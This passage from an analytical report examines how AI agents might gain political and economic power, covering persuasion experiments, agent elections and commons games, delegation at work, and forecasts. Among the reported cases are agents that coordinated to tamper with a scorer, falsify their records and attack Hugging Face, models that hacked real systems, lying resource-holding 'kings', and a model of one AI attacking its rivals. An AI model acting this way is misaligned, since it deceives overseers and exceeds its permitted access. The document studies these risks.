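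A chatbot may persuade people most effectively by hiding its aim in a conversation about the relevant subject. In another test, Velez and colleagues paid users to discuss social media with the chatbot, which had instructions to present social media favourably to some of them. Those users' views moved by 0.17 standard deviations, and more than half of the effect remained three weeks later.

Revealing a chatbot's hidden aim can reduce its influence more than labelling its content as AI-generated. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 UK adults chat with a bot that argued for a policy while instructed to hide its goal. People knew the chat came from a campaign promoting the policy. Support rose by 12.6 points without a label and by 13.1 points with a label saying that AI had generated the content. It rose by only 6.3 points when a notice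 also quoted the bot's instructions, including the one to conceal its goal.

European Union rules that took effect in August 2026 require providers to tell people when they are talking to an AI. Almost everyone in the experiment knew this even without the label. Disclosing the AI's aim worked much better, but the developer of a misaligned agent may not know its aim and so could not disclose it.

### When persuaders compete

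If opposing campaigns use equally persuasive agents, their effects might cancel out. Suppose that one agent moves everyone it talks to by 13 points in favour of a new tax and a rival moves everyone it talks to by 13 points against. If both reach every voter, average opinion stays where it was. If the first reaches 60% of voters and the second 40%, average support rises by

0.6 × 13 − 0.4 × 13 = 2.6 points.

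Better arguments would then matter less than access to voters, which a campaign could buy or a popular app could supply. The calculation assumes that the effects add together, which the persuasion experiments above did not test because each person heard from only one side.

A second persuader might also help people judge better. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims (2025)*, people with mainstream or sceptical views on COVID-19 judged factual claims about it more accurately after two AI debaters had argued opposite sides than after hearing from a single AI consultant. When the consultant argued for what a person already believed, accuracy rose only from 60.0% to 61.3%. The study tested factual claims, so its results may not apply to the many political disputes that are about values.

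Competition also changes what persuaders try to achieve. *Polarization by Design (2025)* mathematically models leaders who use AI to reshape public opinion cheaply. If a leader expects a rival to have the same tools later, the leader has to consider how easily the rival could reverse the change in opinion. This can reduce polarisation, though in some conditions competition increases it.

Competing AI persuaders offset each other only on issues where they disagree. A bank's agents and a supermarket's agents might support different parties, but both could oppose a limit on how many decisions firms may hand to agents. People who wanted the limit would then need their own persuaders, with comparable access to voters. Opposing campaigns might also rent the same model. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that its developer could then favor one side by choosing which positions the model will argue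 for. A misaligned model could also favor one side by arguing slightly less well for the other. The disadvantaged campaign might not notice, just as Anthropic's employees hardly noticed when a weaker model bargained for them.

### Elections among AI agents

In Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, the agents themselves competed for office.

Groups of five agents, each instructed to maximise its own earnings, played 20 rounds. In every round, each agent received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a shared pool. The game multiplied the pool by 1.6 and divided it equally, so an agent got back only 0.32 tokens for each token it gave. An agent did best by giving nothing while the others gave, but if all five gave everything, each ended the round with 32 tokens, compared with 20 if no one gave.

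One agent served as manager. Only the manager could see what each agent had contributed, and it could spend up to 10 tokens a round on punishments and 10 on rewards. Each token spent on punishment took three tokens from the target, and each token spent on a reward gave the target three. Every five rounds, the manager defended its record, candidates made speeches and private offers, and all five agents voted. The candidate with the most votes won.

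Groups running a single model never replaced their manager in 27 elections. Groups that mixed models did so in 4 of 48, and in those cases Grok and Claude took the job from each other. Managers often kept the job because their opponents split the vote. With five voters, a manager can win with two votes if the other three go to different candidates. A run-off between the top two candidates would prevent this, and Seyedin and colleagues suggest term limits.

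These results do not show that voters kept bad managers. In the main mixed-group experiment, agents contributed something in at least 99% of turns, so they had little reason to want a change. In a single-model group, every challenger was a copy of the manager and would probably have done the job similarly.

Paying the manager changed the campaigns more clearly. Without a salary, only Claude and Qwen agents made private offers for votes. When the manager earned five tokens a round, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok agents made them too, and Qwen agents made them more than twice as often. GPT-4o agents never made any. Agents kept only 18% of the deals that the researchers could trace, but some of the messages counted as deals look like ordinary campaigning, such as a promise to reward agents that cooperate. Seyedin and colleagues ran each setup only a few times and don't report how much the results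 varied, so small differences between models may be due to chance.

Agents can also gain authority without an election. In *Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) simulated 18 agents that discussed how to divide their work over 30 rounds, with no votes and no way to enforce a decision. The agents that made the most proposals had the most adopted by others, while talking more or being richer made no reliable difference. This is partly due to the measure, since an agent must make proposals to have any adopted. But the result suggests that an agent could come to lead a group by drafting most of its plans, without seeking office.

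### Rulers of a shared resource

In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Borah (2026) tested what happens when one agent has more power than the rest and nobody can remove it. Four copies of a model shared a pool of $120 for up to 12 rounds. Each could take up to $30 a round, and whatever remained then doubled, up to the original $120. If less than $12 remained, the pool was permanently lost. Groups could therefore keep the pool full by taking no more than $60 a round in total.

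Borah used 11 models to compare groups of equals with three kinds of unequal group. The last column shows how much less often the pool survived all 12 rounds in each kind of unequal group than among equals.

| Ruler | Extra power | Fall in survival rate |
|---|---|---|
| Boss | Takes its share last, after seeing what the others took | 34.5% |
| King | Also has no limit on what it takes | 72.7% |
| King who controls information | Also announces the size of the pool, and can lie | 87.3% |

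Most of these kings served even their own interests badly. An agent's score for a round was a third of what it took plus a quarter of what was left in the pool. If all four agents take $15, $60 is left, so each scores 15/3 + 60/4 = 20, and the pool refills. A king who takes the remaining $75 after the others have taken $15 each scores 25 once and then nothing, while a king who takes $15 every round scores 240 over 12 rounds. When Borah tested six of the models on such choices separately, they chose the sustainable option at least 92% of the time, yet several of them emptied the pool within two rounds when they played as king.

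A few kings were patient, as Thompson expected powerful agents to be. In runs where the pool survived, GPT-4o and o3 kings took little until the last round, then a large share. Their patience therefore protected the other agents only while the king could still gain from later rounds. The game is harsher than most real politics, since the other agents could not talk, punish the king or leave. Borah based the game on an experiment with people, in which unequal power also damaged cooperation, so the problem is not unique to AI.

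Elections can help in a similar setting. In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) had groups of 8 or 20 agents harvest a shared resource for up to six cycles. Four candidates in each group had instructions that made them more or less selfish. In every cycle, the candidates proposed policies, the other agents elected one of them, and everyone then harvested privately. The winner saw what each agent had taken and reported to the group, but could not force anyone to obey.

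Across all models and group sizes, groups with elected leaders harvested 55.4% more in total than leaderless groups and lasted 128.6% longer. Some of this benefit may have come from the candidates themselves, because groups with elections included generous candidates that took little from the resource, while leaderless groups contained only neutral agents.

The comparison with permanent leaders explains better what elections add. These are the results for eight GPT-4o agents with instructions to be truthful:

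| Leadership | Average survival, out of 6 cycles |
|---|---|
| No leader | 1.9 |
| Permanent leader who wants to outdo the others | 1.1 |
| Elected leader | 4.5 |
| Permanent leader who values the group's welfare | 5.8 |

Groups with a good permanent leader did better than groups that held elections, but a group that chose a permanent leader blindly might get a disastrous one. Voters mostly avoided electing such leaders, and the most selfish candidates often received no votes, because candidates' policies tended to reveal their values. A misaligned agent that campaigned as a generous one would be harder to reject. Faulkner and colleagues also ran groups in which agents were allowed to deceive, and elected leaders still helped, though somewhat less.

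### From persuasion to lasting power

To gain lasting power through democratic politics, an agent would have to change how people think, act and vote. The politicians they elected would then have to pass laws, make appointments or approve budgets that favoured agents, and those decisions would have to survive the next election. The table shows how far these experiments tested each step.

| Link | With people | Among AI agents |
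|---|---|---|
| Conversation changes opinions | Tested, with large effects that mostly fade | Tested in the opinion games |
| People act on the conversation | Tested for petitions and small donations | Not tested here |
| Votes change | Tested only for voting plans | Tested in small groups |
| Winners change laws, appointments or budgets | Not tested here | Partly tested: leaders set policies and managers handed out rewards |
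| Those decisions keep the winners in power | Not tested here | Incumbents usually won, but the games did not isolate the reason |

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots could get people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. In two experiments with 14,779 people in total, a chat raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points. But the chats that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst of eight strategies for getting signatures. Chatbots mostly changed the opinions of people who did not yet support a petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did. An agent could therefore gain political influence by mobilising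 existing supporters without changing anyone's opinion.

Votes for candidates seem harder to move. Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?* describes experiments that David Rand and colleagues ran during the 2024 US election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. In the US experiment, a pro-Trump chatbot moved Kamala Harris's supporters almost four points towards Donald Trump on a 100-point scale, and a pro-Harris chatbot moved Trump's supporters about 2.3 points towards Harris. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that the chats seldom changed how people planned to vote. Even a small effect could decide a close election, but only if it reached many people. If 30% of voters used a chatbot that moved its users' votes by one percentage point, the overall vote would shift by 0.3 points.

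The later links could reinforce one another, as in the lobbying cycle that Kulveit and colleagues describe. For example, a party that won with agents' help might pass a law letting agents award public contracts. Opponents could break the cycle by winning an election and repealing the law, as long as officials could still run the contracts without the agents.

An agent might also try to persuade legislators instead of voters. If a legislature of 100 members opposes a bill by 52 votes to 48, changing three members' minds is enough to pass it. A hidden persuader needs a long conversation on the right subject, and a legislator who asks an agent for advice has already started one. But legislators have staff, party loyalties and opponents eager to expose a mistake, so results from paid volunteers may overstate how easily an agent could persuade them.

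## How much influence deployed AI agents have

Deployed AI systems already write software, answer customers' questions and suggest military targets. Whether this gives power to the systems themselves depends on who can stop them. Suppose a bank uses an agent to approve loans. If the agent's developer retrains it and it starts rejecting people from one district, the developer has exercised power over the bank's customers. If the bank lets the agent approve loans without asking anyone, the bank has delegated power that it can still take back. If the agent keeps approving loans after the bank tells it to stop, and hides them from the bank, the agent holds power against the bank's wishes.

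Evidence of AI companies' influence is easy to mistake for evidence of agents' influence. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, reports that companies' AI-related capital spending will exceed $1 trillion worldwide in 2026. That spending gives power to the owners of the data centres, and agents own none. A company that can retrain or withdraw a model also has power over every agent running on it.

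Delegated power can become hard to take back even if no agent disobeys. A bank that replaces its loan officers with an agent can still switch the agent off, but can no longer lend money without it.

### Delegation at work

Gallup regularly polls US employees on how often they use AI at work. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* gives the latest figures, and Kemp's *AI Use at Work Rises* gives those for a year earlier.

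| Use of AI at work | August 2025 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Daily | 10% | 16% |
| A few times a week or more | 23% | 32% |
| A few times a year or more | 45% | 53% |

If daily use kept growing by six percentage points a year, it would reach half of employees in 2032. It is already at 44% in technology companies, but between 8% and 17% in most industries.

The share of workplaces using AI is lower. Lichtenberg gives a Census Bureau figure of 25.0% of US business establishments, with computing and publishing firms above 60%. Large employers probably explain part of the gap, since they adopt AI more readily and each employs many people. Some employees also use AI that their employer has not introduced.

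None of these figures measures delegation directly. A daily user could be someone who asks a chatbot for one synonym a day or someone who lets an agent run the payroll. Answers to Gallup's other questions suggest that most use is closer to the first kind. In May 2026, 65% of employees in organisations that had introduced AI said AI had improved their productivity, but only 14% strongly agreed that it had transformed how work gets done.

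Kulveit and colleagues argue that people have influence partly because institutions need their work, so employment figures are relevant to power. Call centres are a good place to look for a change, since language models can do much of what their staff do. According to Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, global call centre employment is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Of Revelio Labs' 70 quarterly readings since 2009, only the last eight were lower than a year earlier.

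This change of direction is clear but small, and AI may not be the only cause. In the United States, advertisements for customer service jobs began to decline a year before ChatGPT came out. The Philippines has one of the world's largest outsourcing industries, with about 1.9 million workers in 2025, and The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) reports that the industry is still growing.

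Economists at Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 US layoffs that companies blamed on AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. This count misses jobs lost when firms stop hiring, and it includes layoffs for which firms used AI as an excuse. A separate Goldman estimate put the net loss at about 11,000 jobs a month in the industries AI affects most. Announced layoffs blamed on AI peaked at 38,579 in May 2026 and fell to 1,265 in October. Lichtenberg's *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* reports Goldman's view that the wave is only delayed.

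Most workers still have the bargaining power that comes from being needed. People starting their careers may be an exception, since unemployment among young technology workers has risen above the rate for all technology workers.

### From doing the work to supervising it

People can keep their jobs while AI takes over decisions they used to make. *Humans in the Loop* (Armstrong and Shah, 2026) describes a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study of more than 20 companies in healthcare, retail, finance and manufacturing. The researchers interviewed managers, workers and the people who built the companies' AI tools. Wherever companies used these tools, employees spent less time carrying out tasks and more time supervising them.

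Field staff at one insurance company, for example, used to search through manuals and documents themselves to assess the risk to valuable property. The company wants an AI system to find the relevant material and draft an assessment, which the staff would then check. Some customer service employees who used to talk to customers now watch a chatbot do it.

The companies often limited what the AI could do. One technology company used a language model to read and sort customers' questions but not to answer them, because nobody could predict exactly what it would write. An older kind of software sent a standard answer instead.

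Armstrong and Shah saw no significant layoffs linked to the tools and no consistent effect on the skills jobs required. They also found that companies facing similar problems made different choices, which is evidence that competition has so far left managers some choice. The companies began discussing agents only near the end of the study, and the early uses Armstrong and Shah saw were in software, customer service and administration. They consider these uses an incremental advance on office software that already carried out routine tasks and passed difficult cases to a person.

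However, the study mostly covered large, established companies, which change slowly. Armstrong and Shah acknowledge that the bigger change could come from new firms that organise work completely differently. Human control weakens in much the same way in the written scenarios, and a study of established firms would not detect this until those firms started losing business.

### Whether supervisors can keep supervising

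People who check an agent's work keep real control only if they can recognise its mistakes. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that using agents for a long time weakens this ability.

One reason is what they call approval fatigue. Suppose an agent asks its supervisor to approve 400 actions a day and makes one serious mistake in every 1,000. The supervisor would see a mistake about once every two and a half days. Spending 30 seconds on each request would take more than three hours a day, and nearly all of the requests would be fine. Most people would start approving them without reading them. A more reliable agent makes this worse, because its mistakes are rarer.

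Supervisors also take shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on experienced programmers who read an agent's plan and assumed the agent would follow it, or accepted code because it passed automatic tests. These habits save time and usually work, but they fail when an agent departs from its plan or the tests miss a problem.

Over a longer period, people lose skills they no longer practise. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation. The operator of an automated plant takes over only when something unusual goes wrong, which is when the job is hardest, but has had little practice because the machines do the ordinary work. Beginners may be worse off than experts, because someone who has used an agent from the start may never learn enough to judge it. In Lo and Zhao's model of selection, as AI becomes more reliable, fewer people stay able to manage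 without it.

Poor supervision could also affect later agents. Developers often train models on people's judgements of the models' work. If tired supervisors approve bad work, the next model may learn to produce similar work.

Mitchell and colleagues relied on other people's research for their position paper, and some of it is only loosely related to supervising agents. One early study found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Nobody has yet tracked over several years how many errors the supervisors of agents catch. But the general problem is well known from other automated work, and so are some of the remedies. Airline pilots supervise automatic systems for most of a flight, and airlines make them practise emergencies in simulators. Mitchell and colleagues recommend similar measures for agents, such as rotating supervisors, having people do some tasks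 by hand, and designing agents to pause at important decisions instead of asking for constant approval.

These measures cost time, so a company under pressure from competitors may drop them.

### Deference in private conversations

People also hand over personal decisions. *Who's in Charge?* looked for signs of this in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of its four authors worked at Anthropic, and the other two had co-written *Gradual Disempowerment*. To protect users' privacy, a language model rated each conversation and the researchers read only summaries. When the researchers compared the model's ratings with human ratings, more than 95% were within one step on a four-step scale.

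The study counted a conversation as potentially disempowering if it could leave someone with false beliefs, replace their moral judgements with the assistant's, or lead them to act against their values. Asking for help was not enough. In a severe case, an assistant might confirm a user's belief that the government is following them, or a user might let the assistant make decisions in many parts of their life.

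| Finding | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe risk of false beliefs | 0.076%, or about 1 in 1,300 |
| Signs that a user had adopted false beliefs | 0.048%, or about 1 in 2,100 |
| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018%, or about 1 in 5,600 |

Severe risks to moral judgement and action were rarer than severe risks to beliefs, but each occurred in more than 1 in 10,000 conversations. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software. Some users sent a partner or relative messages that the assistant had written and immediately regretted it, using phrases such as "it wasn't me".

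These rates are low, but many people use chatbots. A service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with a severe risk of false beliefs. The number of people harmed could be higher than the conversations show, because someone who regrets taking the assistant's advice may never go back and say so.

The researchers also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate and severe risks became more common, with a sharp rise around June 2025, though their rates stayed below 10%. The rise came at about the time Anthropic released new models, but it could also have happened because users became more willing to discuss personal problems or because different people were giving ratings. People also began discussing riskier subjects more often, but this does not fully explain the rise, because the rates increased within those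 subjects too.

Users rated the potentially disempowering conversations higher than average. They also gave higher ratings to conversations in which they had adopted false beliefs, but lower ratings to those in which they had acted against their values, probably because they regretted what they had done. A developer that trained its models to earn high ratings could therefore teach them to encourage false beliefs. The researchers tested one of Anthropic's training signals on 360 prompts written to invite such behaviour, and found that it didn't encourage the behaviour much but didn't discourage it either.

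In most of these conversations, people asked the assistant to judge or decide for them, and it did. Users delegated this power, and the assistant gained nothing it could use later. This behavior fits the bad-incentives version of the scenario, since users' ratings reward it. However, the study covered only one company's assistant and could not track users across conversations.

### Government decisions

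Governments have given AI systems roles ranging from minor clerical tasks to a cabinet post. According to *Who's in Charge?*, some British members of parliament appear to use language models to help write speeches. In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, named an AI system, Diella, as a minister and said it would take charge of awarding public contracts. But the president's decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running Diella, so legal authority stayed with him.

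AI systems can have more influence in a less formal role. In 2025 ProPublica reported that an engineer at the Trump administration's Department of Government Efficiency had used a language model to pick out contracts that the Department of Veterans Affairs could cancel. The program read only the first part of each contract, and it valued about 1,100 of them at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. Officials made the cancellations, and the engineer told ProPublica that nobody should simply do what his code recommended. But a system that draws up the list still affects the outcome, because busy officials look hardest at what is on it. In simulations by Ji and colleagues, the agents that made the most proposals came to lead their groups without holding any office.

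The most serious case is the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven, a military system made by Palantir, helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike hit a school in the city of Minab and killed about 120 children. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

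Maven reportedly used Anthropic's model Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said a human makes the final decision on a strike. He also said he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike on the school.

According to these accounts, military officers decided what to hit, and no one has claimed that an AI system ordered a strike or disobeyed an officer. The dispute is about how much judgment the officers exercised when they approved targets. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. If 50 officers were checking targets at any time, each could have spent about 72 minutes on a target, but with only five officers, that falls to about seven minutes. Officers may also have approved many of the targets before the war began. Without knowing how many officers checked the targets and when, nobody outside the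 military can tell whether people were making the decisions or merely confirming them.

The intelligence could also have been out of date without AI, and human analysts using it might have made the same mistake. But they would probably have taken longer to reach 1,000 targets, which would have given others more time to notice.

### Agents that acted against instructions

The clearest recent cases of agents doing what nobody wanted come from tests of their hacking skills. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models broke into real computer systems outside the company. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet.

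In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic judged the models' behaviour to be misaligned because the models dismissed evidence that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. Anthropic found no attempt by the models to conceal what they had done. The models were therefore carrying out their assigned tasks on systems where nobody wanted them to, rather than conspiring.

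The OpenAI test that Lo and Zhao cite involved far more coordination. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the fullest account. Investigators from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent six days at OpenAI. They focused on 7 to 13 July, when OpenAI was running agents on a hacking test with an automatic scorer. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but roughly 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

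The agents organised several large projects to find a general way to fool or tamper with the scorer. By pooling what they learned, they got further than any of them could have alone. Some risked their own scores to run experiments whose results would help the group. They also looked for ways to falsify the records of their work, because they wrongly believed the scorer would check how they had reached their answers.

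This shows that a developer cannot assume agents will stay separate just because it intended them to. Testing one agent at a time would also have missed the sharing of work. But these agents had little reason to keep secrets, because they all faced the same scorer and one agent's success took nothing away from another's. Agents working for competing firms would have more to lose by helping one another.

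METR concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Their goal was to do well on a test. The attack is still a small example of instrumental convergence, because agents with a narrow goal sought information and access that nobody had given them. Agents with a drive for lasting power might instead try to keep resources after the test had ended, for example, or to prevent their developer from retraining them.

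In both companies' cases, the testers had asked the agents to hack something, so the incidents provide little evidence about how often an agent that books flights or writes reports would break the rules. But they show that today's models can do serious damage against their developers' wishes when the safeguards around them fail.

### Moltbook

In January 2026 a social network called Moltbook opened for AI agents, and people could only watch. More than a million agents registered within days. They debated philosophy, exchanged technical advice, drafted a constitution and founded a parody religion called Crustafarianism. Some observers thought this was the beginning of an independent machine society.

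Moltbook's number of accounts gave a misleading impression of its size. The security company Wiz gained access to its database and found that about 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million registered agents, or about 88 each. Moltbook also could not verify that a post came from an agent, so people could pass off their own posts as an agent's.

Ning Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to work out which posts people had influenced. Agents left to themselves checked the site on a regular schedule, and instructions from a person disrupted that schedule. Li traced six episodes that attracted worldwide attention, including the religion and declarations of hostility to humanity. None began with an account that was clearly acting on its own. Three began with accounts whose irregular timing suggested a person was involved, and the evidence on the other three was mixed or too thin to decide. This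 method cannot detect a person who told an agent in advance to start a religion and then left it alone, so people may have staged more than the timing reveals.

Even the posts that agents wrote unaided may not show a society forming its own norms. elsiejang1 notes in *Moltbook and the pluralist turn in AGI governance* that most of the agents ran on copies of the same Claude model with the same supporting software, so their shared culture could be one model's habits repeated thousands of times. Similarly, very large groups in Flint and colleagues' simulations always settled on the word that their model favoured.

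Moltbook shows how quickly people will connect their agents to one another once they have a way to. Many of those agents had access to their owners' email and files, so a harmful instruction that spread between them could have done real damage even if none of the agents had goals of their own.

### What would reveal a shift of power

Most of the available figures count how many people use AI, but everyone could use it and still make every important decision themselves. EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026) summarises the measurements that Kulveit and colleagues proposed, which are closer to measuring AI's influence. They include AI's share of economic output, of major company decisions and of cultural production, as well as its use in making policy and law. The table compares these and some other possible indicators with what researchers measure now.

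| Indicator | What it would show | What exists in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Use of AI by firms and employees | How widely people could delegate | Regular surveys |
| Jobs and hiring | Whether institutions still need people's work | Regular figures, but the part due to AI is uncertain |
| Income earned by AI, separate from labour and capital | Whether economic weight is leaving people | Figures on investment in AI, but none on its income |
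| Major company decisions made without a person | How much authority firms have delegated | Case studies such as Armstrong and Shah's |
| AI's part in laws, court rulings and military targeting | How much authority states have delegated | Scattered reports, many of them disputed |
| Errors that supervisors catch | Whether human approval means anything | No regular figures |
| Ability to work without agents | Whether people could take delegated power back | No regular figures |
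| Deference in conversations | Whether people give up their own judgement | One large study of one company's assistant |
| Actions against instructions | Whether agents hold power of their own | Companies' disclosures and a few outside investigations |

Kulveit and colleagues did not specify what level of any indicator should lead a government to act. A threshold for AI's share of company decisions would be hard to set, because a firm might sensibly let agents make thousands of small purchases while its directors decide whether to build a factory.

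The two indicators that lack regular figures would be among the most informative, and an organisation could measure both cheaply. A bank could test whether supervisors are paying attention by slipping a few deliberately bad loans into the requests its agent sends for approval and counting how many are approved. It could test whether it can take back the power it has given the agent by switching the agent off for a day each year and having staff make the loans. If staff managed fewer loans each year, the bank would be losing control of its lending, even if the agent had never disobeyed an instruction.

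## Evidence and forecasts on whether the assumptions hold

A bank whose staff no longer know how to lend without its agent could train new loan officers if it had a few years. Whether it would have that time depends on how far the scenario's four assumptions hold, and evidence from late 2026 supports some of them better than others.

### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

An intelligence explosion would probably begin with AI doing AI research, so an early sign would be a developer whose progress speeds up as AI takes over more of the work. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant overall acceleration in October. AI was automating some parts of the research, but people remained involved. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), Google's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above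 the trend, which Google attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

Yet the share of Google's code changes done mainly by AI rose from about 44% in April to 91% in September, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). About 88% of changes still needed repeated guidance or contributions from people.

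Both findings can be true if writing code is not the slowest part of research. Suppose a project takes 100 days, of which 30 go into writing code and 70 into choosing ideas, running experiments and interpreting the results. An AI that writes code ten times as fast cuts the 30 days to 3. The whole project then takes 73 days, which is only about 1.4 times as fast, and even instant coding could not bring it below 70 days.

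Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* compares the remaining work to the later stages of an employee's career. New staff fix problems that someone else has specified. More experienced staff are given a goal and work out how to reach it, and the most senior decide which problems are worth working on. An AI that designed its own successor would need to do the senior work too.

Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded less cautious in an interview published on 29 November. Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. Google had released four Gemini 4 models in the five weeks to 18 November. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026) adds that AI agents already control part of the computing power used to develop the next ones. This could be consistent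 with the October report, because AI could help a lot and still only make up for research getting harder. But Google also has reasons to play down a danger in a safety report and to emphasize its progress in an interview.

### Forecasts of a sudden leap

Some forecasters now expect the leap soon. Early in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Patel had seen how fast AI improved at problems whose answers a computer can check, and thought automated research would produce many years of progress in one. Patel cites an assessment that METR made after three months inside Anthropic as evidence that the speed-up has begun, so Google's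 experience may not be typical.

The researchers Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo debated the same question that month in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI better than any human expert. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50% and expects superintelligence in 2027. Erdil expects AI to be able to beat any video game on the Steam store and fold laundry at roughly human speed by next year, but gives 2040 as the median date for full automation.

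Paul Christiano's view is more surprising, since he had taken over from Hanson in arguing for gradual change. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano now sees a one-in-three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year, if nobody slows down. Christiano also sees a 50% chance that pressing ahead at full speed ends disastrously.

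The main reason to expect something slower is that AI research depends on the outside world. A computer can check a proof at once, but a travel-booking agent has to fail with real customers before its developers can learn from the failures. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss how this could cause delays, because developers have to wait for the data and people may not want to be test subjects. In an earlier interview with Patel, Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu argued more broadly that the Industrial Revolution required changes in farming, transport, law, finance and cities as well as more horsepower. They expect very smart AI to be one part of a similarly wide change.

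A reader named Jim, who uses AI at work every day, made the same kind of objection, telling Patel that he saw no sign of such a leap. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel agreed that today's models lack basic learning abilities and that this holds them back in ordinary jobs. But he argued that if AI research turned out to be easier to automate than Jim's job, the leap could still come while most offices looked much as they do now.

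These forecasts differ somewhat from foom, in which one system outstrips everyone else. If three companies automated their research within weeks of one another, Kokotajlo would be right about the explosion, but the world might still contain many rival agents. Gradual disempowerment would then happen much faster, and customers, voters and officials would have months instead of decades to notice it. A leap therefore undermines the scenario of competing agents mainly if it leaves one developer far ahead.

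### How far apart the developers are

By public measures, the leading developers are close together. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka used benchmark scores to compare models that anyone can download with the best ones that companies sell but don't release for download. On 3 December the best downloadable model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) found a wider gap in cybersecurity, a skill that matters more if agents attack one another.

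The lead also changes hands. In September 2026, Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026) suggested that Google might be hoping to retake the lead from Anthropic's and OpenAI's best models. Google began releasing Gemini 4 the following month.

But comparing public models may understate how far behind Kimi is. Axios's *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) reports that both companies hold models far more powerful than those they sell. If one of these were six months ahead of the best public model, Kimi would be nine months behind the leader instead of three. Nobody outside the companies can measure the gap between their internal and public models, and it will grow if they start keeping their best models for internal use, as staff at both have discussed.

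Free weights also don't come with the computers needed to run them. Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, told the podcaster in August that about a third of the computing capacity coming online in 2026 was for OpenAI and Anthropic. A small firm can download Kimi, but it can't run a million copies. So there may be many thousands of competing agents but only a handful of companies that can run large numbers of them or train better ones.

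### What decides between one winner and many

How much a lead of three or nine months matters depends on what the leader can do with it. In *The Polarity Problem*, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model a contest between two power-seeking AI systems, one of which started developing earlier. An attack in their model is any action that permanently disempowers a rival that has not prepared a defence. Three lengths of time decide the outcome:

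- attack time, which the leader needs to plan and carry out an attack
- defence time, which the rival needs to protect itself
- lag time, by which the rival started later.

The leader wins outright if

attack time < lag time + defence time.

The table applies this rule to a three-month and a nine-month lag.

| Lag | Attack time | Defence time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2 months | 1 month | One winner, since 2 < 4 |
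| 3 months | 6 months | 1 month | Both survive, since 6 > 4 |
| 3 months | 6 months | 4 months | One winner, since 6 < 7 |
| 9 months | 6 months | 1 month | One winner, since 6 < 10 |

If an attack takes six months, a rival with a quick defence can survive a three-month lag but not a nine-month one. If defending takes longer than attacking, the leader wins whatever the lag. For someone who expects a lag of months and attacks that take days, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein put the chance of a single winner at 92% or more.

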